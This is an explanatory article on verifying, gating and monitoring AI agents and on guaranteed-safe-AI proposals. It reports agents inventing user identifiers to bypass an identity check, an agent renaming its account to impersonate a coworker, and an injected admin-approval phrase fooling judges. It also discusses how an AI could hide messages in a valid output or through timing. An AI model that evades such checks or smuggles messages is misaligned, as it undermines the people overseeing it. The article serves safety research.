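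They repeated the test with four language models and also in CityLearn, a simulation of buildings that share battery storage. Each entry covers 15 runs.

| Model | Grid, safe end states only | Grid, SiLR | Buildings, safe end states only | Buildings, SiLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0 | 15 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
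| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0 | 15 | 5 | 15 |

The stricter gate recovered five building runs because one of the three scenarios needs only a single action. Gemma's failures all came from another scenario. SiLR admitted everything Gemma proposed there, but Gemma never proposed the action that would have finished the repair.

### What SiLR guarantees

SiLR has a proven invariance guarantee for the healthy part of the grid. If the simulator predicts the live system exactly, a line within its limit stays within it, whatever the language model proposes. This holds even if an attacker controls the model, because the verifier does not use the model's reasoning.

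The guarantee is weaker for lines that are already overloaded. A rise of 5% per step compounds to 48% over the eight steps of a normal run, and an overload could grow nearly fivefold over 32 steps. The proof also does not show that the overloads ever end. An agent that proposes to do nothing passes every check, since nothing gets worse. Zhou and colleagues tried attacks that made the agent stall this way, and counted them as contained because the grid ended no worse than without intervention. In a real grid an overloaded line heats up, but the state in these experiments does not record how long a line has been overloaded.

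The rule could also block a necessary repair if the only way out makes one line temporarily worse. Zhou and colleagues checked 689 recoverable states with both voltage problems and overloaded lines, and all of them had a recovery route that the rule permits. They also listed 42,410 unsafe actions in these states. The total-score gate admitted 40.6% of them, the gate that rejects only new problems admitted 63.2%, and SiLR admitted none. For the grid, SiLR's result is almost true by definition, because the unsafe actions appear to be the ones that its rule forbids.

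The item-by-item comparison also served as a training reward, so that the agent might learn to recover without a gate. On nine hard scenarios, this training raised recovery without the gate from 35 of 45 runs (77.8%) to 38 (84.4%). Agents trained to reduce the number of overloaded lines did worse than untrained ones, at 66.7%. On 15 new scenarios, the agent trained with the comparison reward recovered in 14 and the untrained one in 9.

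### Rules that a gate can enforce

SiLR can rely on a simulator, but most agents use tools such as email and payments, where a gate has to judge each call before it happens. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) identifies the rules that such a gate can enforce without ever interfering with an agent that would have complied. They are the rules for which every violation happens at a definite step, provided that the gate can track the relevant history. Examples are a daily cap on transfers to one recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access.

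Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has no way to determine whether a confirmation will follow. Blocking the payment interferes with an agent that would have confirmed it, but allowing it risks a payment that is never confirmed and that the gate can't reverse.

Recurrence has the same form. A system outside its safe set may always return later, so it never definitely violates the requirement at any step, and a gate of this kind can't enforce it. A deadline would fix this in principle, because missing it is a definite violation. However, Ray's theorem assumes that blocking an action has no effect, so that doing nothing never breaks a rule. A deadline can pass while the agent does nothing, as it can for the car approaching an obstacle.

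Many rules also depend on a judgement, such as whether an email contains personal information. For these rules, the gate has to use a fallible classifier, and can at best guarantee a limit on how often the classifier misses a violation. Ray calibrates this limit with conformal prediction, as in the previous section, and divides the risk allowed for a whole episode equally among its steps.

In a test of 23 language-model judges, every judge blocked everything when the limit on missed violations was 5%. We can learn little about the judges from this, because the method needs at least 19 violations for calibration to certify a 5% limit, and it had only 17 or 18, half of the 35 in the data. It would have blocked everything even with a perfect judge. At a limit of 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of harmless requests.

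The certificate also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the judge. When Ray inserted a short phrase claiming an administrator's approval into the text the judges read, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges.

### What agents do after a block

Blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate. After a block, one stops and the other tries a new violation. Recordings of agents running without a gate therefore can't show how well a gate will work.

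He then ran an agent on 949 tasks in which an attacker had planted malicious instructions. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 but blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. With a milder gate, which blocked 12% of calls, 30 attacks succeeded, and the drop from 45 could be due to chance. When he compared the same 389 tasks with and without the milder gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Some of those 22 may be due to variation between runs, if the agent's outputs were random.

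Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety for language-model agents. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature approach, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods. They report a study of agents that handle customer transactions, in which a gate blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, agents invented user identifiers to get past the identity check or found another unsafe route. These results come from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main claims their lowest certainty rating.

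Replacing an action seems to work better than blocking it. Agent-C, a system that Dantas and colleagues review, checks rules while the language model is still writing a command and steers the model to one that complies. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Agent-C replaces one action at a time, and Dantas and colleagues found no system that responds to a violation by producing a new plan that provably satisfies the rules.

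Someone also has to write the rules in a formal language. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's translations of planning problems into formal language were almost always grammatical, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Even a gate that perfectly enforces a mistranslated rule does not protect against the danger the rule was meant to prevent.

### Predicting violations from past behaviour

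Some monitors try to predict a violation before the agent proposes it. ProbGuard, which Dantas and colleagues also review, learns a *Markov chain* from recordings of the agent, the same kind of model as the three-state example at the start.

Suppose a household robot sometimes reaches a state where a fork is in the microwave. In 400 recorded visits to this state, the robot next took the fork out 300 times, switched the microwave on 60 times, and did something else 40 times. Under the chain, the probability that the microwave starts before the fork comes out is 60/360, or one in six. If the monitor's limit is 10%, it intervenes as soon as the fork goes in, before anything has gone wrong.

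With 400 visits, a standard bound puts the true chance of switching on at the next step between 8% and 22%, with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within one percentage point would take about 18,000 visits.

Like the three-state example, the chain is valid only if the probabilities are the same on every visit. This is doubtful here because a robot that has just read a request to heat some soup is more likely to press the button than one that is clearing up. The recordings were also made without interventions, so by Ray's argument they can't show what the agent will do after one.

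ProbGuard cut unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65%, so about a third remained. In driving, it gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation, with no false alarms. The longest warning would give the car in the earlier example more than the four seconds it needs to brake from 20 metres per second, but a guarantee of recovery requires even the shortest warning to leave enough time.

### Undoing and compensating

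Programmers often protect software by saving its state at intervals and returning to the last good copy after an error. This *rollback* undoes changes inside the computer, but Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that it doesn't undo effects on outside services. An agent that sends an email and then rolls back loses its record of sending it, but the recipient still has the email.

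Rollback can add to the harm. If the agent paid an invoice just before the error, the restored agent may pay it again. Banks and shops normally prevent this by using a key attached to each request to recognise repeats. But a language model writes its request afresh each time, so a key based on the wording may not match the original.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask Alex Turner, a coworker, where some files were. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have restored the account's original name.

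One study examined 95 failed runs of agent teams. In 35 of them, restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough for recovery. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents usually ignored it. These figures are rough because a language model annotated the runs and people did not check each record.

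*Undoing* an action restores the state before it, as when an agent deletes a draft it has just created. *Compensating* for an action means taking a further action to make up for its effects, such as refunding a mistaken charge. The refund returns the customer's money, but the customer may have paid an overdraft fee or lost trust in the shop. Compensation can also fail, and an agent that compensates for its own action can make a new mistake.

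Which states can count as safe depends on what the state includes. If it covers only the agent's computer, a rollback always returns the system to the safe set, but this guarantee doesn't cover an email the agent has already sent. If the state also records what has happened outside the computer, then once someone has read the email, the system can never return to a state in which nobody has. When the email contains a patient's medical records, any state in which someone has read it is a failure state, and only a check before sending can prevent it.

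For payments, a designer can define the safe set more loosely, as the states in which every mistaken payment has been returned. A payment to the wrong account then puts the system in a dangerous state, from which it recovers with some probability. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a month, sends 1% of them to the wrong account, and gets the money back in 90% of those cases. It permanently loses one payment a month on average, and has a 37% chance of losing none in a given month.

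A delay can make some actions reversible for a while. If payments wait in a queue for an hour, the agent or a person can cancel them during that time. A gate that holds each payment until its confirmation arrives can also enforce Ray's payment rule. But a delay doesn't help with urgent actions such as braking, because the car keeps moving while the command waits.

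## Two proposals for general AI agents

The agents in the previous section work in settings that somebody has described in advance, such as a power grid or a queue of payments. Nobody can write such a description for an AI system that acts across a whole economy and outperforms its supervisors at most tasks, but two proposals aim for guarantees about such systems. Vanessa Kosoy, who develops mathematical theories of AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want), proposes an agent that starts with several hypotheses about the world and sometimes lets a human act in its place. The other proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, lets an AI's outputs take effect only if they come with a mathematical guarantee.

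### Delegating to an adviser

In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent at each step either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to a human adviser. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes how the environment works and how the adviser would behave in it.

Trial and error is a poor way to learn when one error can be irreversible, so Kosoy's agent takes an action itself only if it is confident enough that the adviser might have taken it. It can judge this even in states where it hasn't watched the adviser, because its hypotheses also predict the adviser's behaviour there. The more weight the agent gives to the distant future, the more cautious it becomes.

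An earlier version of the theory assumed that the adviser never takes an action that loses value in the long term. This assumption fails when a catastrophe is already on its way.

Suppose a chemical tank is overheating and has a 1% chance of exploding each minute it stays hot. Opening one of four valves would end the danger permanently, but the engineer doesn't know which. Opening a wrong valve adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of an explosion, a fifth of the risk from a minute's delay. If the engineer phones the manufacturer and waits 30 minutes for the answer, the chance of an explosion is 26%. Trying the valves one by one, at a minute each, takes 2.5 minutes on average and involves 1.5 wrong valves, so the total risk is about 2.8%.

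The plant loses 1% of its future every minute the tank stays hot, so the earlier theory applies only if the adviser opens the right valve at once. An engineer who could do that would not need the AI. Kosoy wants a guarantee for an AI that prevents catastrophes its human supervisors can't prevent, such as someone else building a dangerous AI.

### Safe, dangerous and corrupt states

Kosoy's solution divides states into three kinds. In *dangerous* states a catastrophe is about to happen, and in *safe* states somebody has prevented it. In *corrupt* states the adviser or the agent's inputs are compromised, so the agent can't trust its rewards or advice.

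The adviser's behaviour in dangerous states is judged against an imagined environment without the catastrophe. In each dangerous state, the real environment behaves like the imagined one with probability $1-\delta$, and with probability $\delta$ anything may happen. For the tank, $\delta$ is 1.2%. In the imagined plant, reading gauges or opening the wrong valve loses nothing in the long run, because the engineer can still open the right valve later.

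The adviser must meet three conditions:

- In dangerous states, the adviser takes no action that would lead to corruption or lose long-run value in the imagined environment, except for slips with probability at most $\delta$ per step.
- In safe states, the adviser never loses long-run value and never leaves the safe set.
- In all uncorrupted states, the adviser picks the best action with probability greater than some fixed $\varepsilon$, apart from the same slips.

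An engineer who dithers therefore qualifies, provided there is always some chance of opening the right valve.

### The regret bound

The agent weights a reward $n$ steps ahead by $(1-\alpha)^n$, so it effectively plans about $1/\alpha$ steps ahead. Its utility is the weighted average of its rewards and lies between 0 and 1. *Regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with an agent that knows the true hypothesis from the start. Let $\bar\tau$ be the expected number of steps the best policy needs to reach the safe set in the imagined environment.

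Kosoy proves that some policy for the agent has a regret of at most the order of

$$\delta\,\bar\tau^{1/4}\,\alpha^{-3/4},$$

whichever hypothesis is true. This simplified form applies when $\delta$ is much larger than $\alpha$, so that the catastrophe would normally strike within the agent's horizon, and $\bar\tau$ is much shorter than that horizon. The hidden constant depends on the number of hypotheses, on $\varepsilon$ and on how the safe states behave. The theorem also assumes a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and rewards that the agent can observe in every uncorrupted state.

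The proof has three main steps.

1. Remove the catastrophe. At regular intervals the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. It delegates whenever it isn't sure that the adviser might take the recommended action. It discards hypotheses that have become very improbable and those whose recommendations it refused to carry out. In the imagined environments its regret is at most of order $(\bar\tau\alpha)^{1/4}$.
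2. Change the rewards to 1 in safe states and at most one half in dangerous ones. The same bound on regret still applies, and it now limits the time spent in danger, because every extra step there costs at least $\alpha/2$, apart from discounting. A regret of $\rho$ therefore allows a total time in danger of order $\bar\tau + \rho/\alpha$.
3. Put the catastrophe back. It strikes with probability at most $\delta$ per step in danger, so its total probability is of order $\delta(\bar\tau + \rho/\alpha)$. Substituting $(\bar\tau\alpha)^{1/4}$ for $\rho$ gives $\delta\bar\tau + \delta\bar\tau^{1/4}\alpha^{-3/4}$, and the second term is the larger one.

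The bound is therefore the catastrophe's rate multiplied by the time the agent needs to learn. If the horizon is a million steps, $\bar\tau$ is 10 and the hidden constant is 1, the learning time is about 56,000 steps. The guarantee is informative only if the catastrophe takes much longer than that to occur on average. If it takes longer than a million steps, the agent can mostly ignore it. The ratio between these two limits grows with the horizon, from 18 here to about 560 for a horizon of $10^{12}$ steps.

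### A code that only the adviser can recognise

Kosoy's own example works like a combination lock. The keys are 0, 1 and delete. Entering the right code of $n$ digits and then pressing one more digit key to confirm averts the catastrophe, while confirming a wrong code causes it. The adviser doesn't know the code and presses keys at random, but recognises the right code when it is complete. The adviser then confirms it with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise deletes a digit. If the complete code is wrong, the adviser almost always deletes a digit.

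Suppose the code has 20 digits, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per step. On average, the adviser alone would see the right code about 0.024 times before the catastrophe, and would therefore avert it in at most about one case in 400.

Suppose an agent has narrowed the code down to 50 candidates. It types a candidate and lets the adviser choose the next key. If the adviser deletes a digit, the agent retypes it and asks again. After 44 deletions in a row, the agent moves to the next candidate, because the adviser would have confirmed the right code by then with 99% probability. The search takes about 3,200 steps on average, so there is about a 3% chance that the catastrophe happens before it ends. The adviser's rare mistakes add about one percentage point to the risk. If the agent confirmed a random candidate without asking, it would be wrong 49 times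 out of 50.

Kosoy's bound is much weaker than this calculation. When the horizon is $n^6$ steps and the catastrophe happens every $n^5$ steps on average, her agent fails with probability of order $n^{-1/4}$, whereas the adviser alone fails with probability tending to 1. Even if the constant factor is 1, the code must have 10,000 digits before $n^{-1/4}$ falls to 10%.

In the terms of the first section, this is a reach-avoid property followed by invariance, since the agent reaches the safe set and the best policy never leaves it. The theorem does not cover systems that keep slipping back into danger. In the three-state example, every action in the safe state has some chance of leading back to danger, so no policy meets Kosoy's conditions. Her theory allows small leaks only in dangerous states. She thinks an agent could realistically rearrange the world so that there is no further threat of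 a catastrophe the adviser couldn't handle, perhaps by building other agents and then shutting itself down.

### Safe only in the limit

*Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that it may be unreasonable to require lifetime safety of any agent. Even if an agent learns correctly from observation what people value, some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, so there is a positive probability that they write this sequence into the agent's memory. The agent therefore can't be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. It is presumably still *asymptotically safe*, meaning that it behaves safely in the long run, because the share of flipped bits settles at a tiny rate that a competent learner can allow for.

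The argument rules out certainty but not epsilon-safety. Suppose the chance of such a corruption is one in a trillion in the first year. If it stays the same, an agent that runs for ever will eventually be corrupted. But one commenter suggests that misleading an agent with more data would take more false evidence. If the chance halved every year for this reason, the total risk over all time would be two in a trillion.

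Asymptotic safety is also a weak property on its own because, like recurrence, it allows any behaviour over the next million steps. Kosoy replies in the comments that delegative reinforcement learning is safe in more than this asymptotic sense. Her regret bound counts everything the agent does from its first step, including its mistakes while learning. But the bound becomes small only in the limit of long horizons and rare catastrophes, and it doesn't cover a cosmic ray that strikes while the agent is in a safe state, because leaks from safe states violate her assumptions.

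In the same discussion, Kosoy suggests extending the theory beyond finite environments by assuming that the adviser can always return to the best course within a certain time. Another commenter objects that returning is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy replies that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption holds approximately. Neither offers evidence, and whether mistakes can be undone probably depends on the domain, since a driver can reverse most wrong turns but a leaked medical record can't be made private again.

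### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Kosoy's guarantee depends on how an agent learns. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part framework that requires a guarantee about what an AI does but leaves open how developers produce it.

- The *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. For each state and action, it gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A set with one member is an ordinary random model, and a larger set expresses uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.
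- The *safety specification* gives every pair of a policy and a world model a score between 0 and 1.
- The *verifier* computes this score or puts bounds on it.

A system counts as guaranteed safe if its verified score falls within a permitted range. Ideally, public deliberation about acceptable risks should determine that range.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through black-box simulators and models that human experts have fully audited, to models formally derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the opinions of human judges to an encoding of everything people might want. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests to proofs short enough for people to read. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues require at least a verifier that can measure, after a finite time, how much of the state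 space it has not yet covered.

### Specifying a return

A specification can demand a return to safety. Because it may be any function of policy and world model with values between 0 and 1, it can be the reach-avoid probability

$$\varphi(\pi, m) = \min_{P}\; P(\text{the system reaches } G \text{ within } k \text{ steps without first entering } F),$$

where $P$ ranges over all the distributions that the world model $m$ allows under the policy $\pi$. Recurrence would fit the definition too. In formal methods, a "safety property" is one whose violations happen at a definite step, which excludes recurrence. Dalrymple and colleagues note that they use the word in a broader sense.

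Their deployment plans also include a way to return to safety. They want a monitor to watch for signs that the world model is wrong and to disable the AI if it finds any. Since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup has its own smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions.

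*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* goes further and suggests verifying only that the main controller keeps the system within the recoverable states (an invariance property). The verifier then has to predict the main controller only a step or two ahead, as in the shields described earlier. The backup has to return the system to safety, and this needs a separate proof.

A proof about a return relies on the model for fewer steps than a proof about a whole run. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this lower bound is 98% for a return that takes 20 steps and 37% for 1,000 steps of invariance. If the system has to return fifty times, however, the proof again relies on the model for 1,000 steps.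 Using the formula also requires knowing $\epsilon$, which is hard to estimate for situations that have never occurred.

### Where ARIA's programme stands

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. It started in 2024 and aimed to show that frontier AI could be useful in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind *gatekeepers*, which check its outputs before they take effect.

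ARIA announced a change of course in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), because AI had advanced faster than it expected. Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems and moved that part's £18 million to open-source tools for producing formal models and proofs with AI agents. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

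The applications of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now focus on cybersecurity. The programme's page lists eight funded projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems, but the existing projects will run to completion.

Ammann still describes the original plan of certifying a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller as one system, and her list of possible certificates includes reach-avoid supermartingales and barrier functions. But this work belongs to a later stage, when the tools are more mature. The programme's new projects will therefore mostly test whether AI can help prove software correct, and will provide less evidence on whether a physical system returns to safety.

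### The model and the world

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, objects that a proof is always about a simplified model, never the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. A proof showed that the lander's software would run as designed, but it didn't cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer.

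The published reply is that a model can be imprecise and still true. For example, a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature doesn't predict its exact value, but a proof can rely on it. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, because it allows everything that can happen in reality and possibly more. According to the reply, a monitor can also detect when the model is wrong and switch to a backup.

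For the delivery robot near the staircase, a model that is true in more conditions gives a weaker guarantee. The robot's risk of 0.12% per excursion holds on a dry floor, where it slips with probability 0.1, but not on a wet one. A model with an upper bound of 0.2 on the slip probability is true on both floors and guarantees a risk of at most 1.2%. A model with an upper bound of 0.5 is true on almost any floor, but it guarantees only that the risk is at most 25%, which is useless for a robot that slips every day.

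Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is another of the main critiques, doubts that useful overapproximations are feasible for the systems that matter. People are the hardest to overapproximate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing all the ways a person might behave and proving that the specification holds for each. Hardly any specification will hold for everything a person could do, but if the list leaves something out, the proof may not cover what happens. The reply to critics accepts part of this point, saying that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains.

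Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a real guarantee would make runtime monitoring pointless. This seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests the model. The argument is still a fair warning about the word "guaranteed". A monitor can detect an error only after it has had some effect, so the system is safe only if the backup works from whatever state the error has left it in. Proving that requires a second model, which can also be wrong.

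Deterministic systems can also differ from their models. A short circuit in the lander's computer would make the proof's guarantee fail even if every part of the landing were predictable. Dickson's related objection, that a proof needs complete data on the initial conditions, applies mainly to deterministic models, since a model that allows a range of outcomes can start from a range of states. Randomness does make modelling errors harder to notice, as with the robot on the wet floor.

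### Defining harm

Critics also say that nobody can formally define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that this is difficult, because the concept is vague and a measurable substitute that works in normal situations may stop working when a capable AI optimises for it. Thomas Dietterich, in a comment that the reply quotes, says that safety in an open world can't be proved because a proof would require a perfect measure of one's own uncertainty.

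The main answer is to avoid a general definition of harm. For each application, designers can list the states the system must not enter and treat the rest as a reach-avoid problem. Narrow AI systems can look for gaps in the list. A further reply is that most other approaches to AI safety face the same problem, and that outsiders can at least inspect an explicit specification.

The reply also suggests that verifying recoverability makes the specification easier to write, but this helps only a little. The backup has to bring the system back without passing through a failure state, so somebody still has to specify which states are failures. If a mail agent's specification doesn't mention medical records, the agent can send them to a stranger and still pass every recoverability check.

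Proposals for DNA synthesis machines show how a specification can avoid the word "harm". The reply suggests testing whether any protein coded by a sequence could help a virus enter human cells, and blocking the sequence if so. This would also block some useful gene therapies. In the comments, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, describes a simpler rule that lets the machine make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. This specification is easy to write and check, but the board has to decide what is dangerous.

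An AI could also cause harm through an output that satisfies the specification, for example by hiding a message in the details of a correct solution. The proposed defence is to require a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter points out that the AI might still send information through the time or energy it uses.

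These difficulties would also arise with a perfectly predictable agent, for example if its designer forgot to list the medical records. Randomness adds a decision about how much risk is acceptable, which Ammann treats as an open question about whose preferences should count. Probabilities also give little protection against a capable AI that looks for gaps in a specification, because it may go to a weak spot every time, even if random noise would rarely hit it.

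### Finding proofs and keeping them valid

Hatfield-Dodds thinks the weights of large neural networks are far too complex to reason about. The reply largely agrees, but says the proofs would not be about the weights. In Omohundro's version, the AI must supply a proof with each solution, and a gatekeeper lets the solution through only if the proof is correct. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one.

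AI systems have become much better at finding proofs. When the reply appeared, their success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formalised mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By 2026, Ammann expected attention to shift from the proofs to the specifications and assumptions behind them. There is also evidence that verified software withstands attacks. In an American defence research programme, formally verified components, including an operating system's core, held up against professional attackers on real vehicles, one of them a crewed helicopter.

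Physical systems with neural controllers are harder. Ammann acknowledges that finding an exact proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. She suggests neural certificates instead, which she expects to take much less computation to check than to find. The certificates described earlier also take a lot of computation to check, and by 2024 they had been applied only to systems with at most four state variables. Better theorem provers do not remove this computation, which deterministic systems also require, though noise adds to it.

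Dickson expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues propose approving an AI for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. According to the reply to critics, short guarantees are useful enough when a backup is available.

This objection depends on randomness more than the others do. In a deterministic system, a proof that no step leaves a safe set holds indefinitely, but in a noisy system each renewal adds risk. If each daily approval allows a 1% chance of failure, the chance of a failure within a year can be as high as 97%. Keeping the yearly risk to 1% would require a daily limit of about 0.003% and a model accurate enough to verify that the limit is met.
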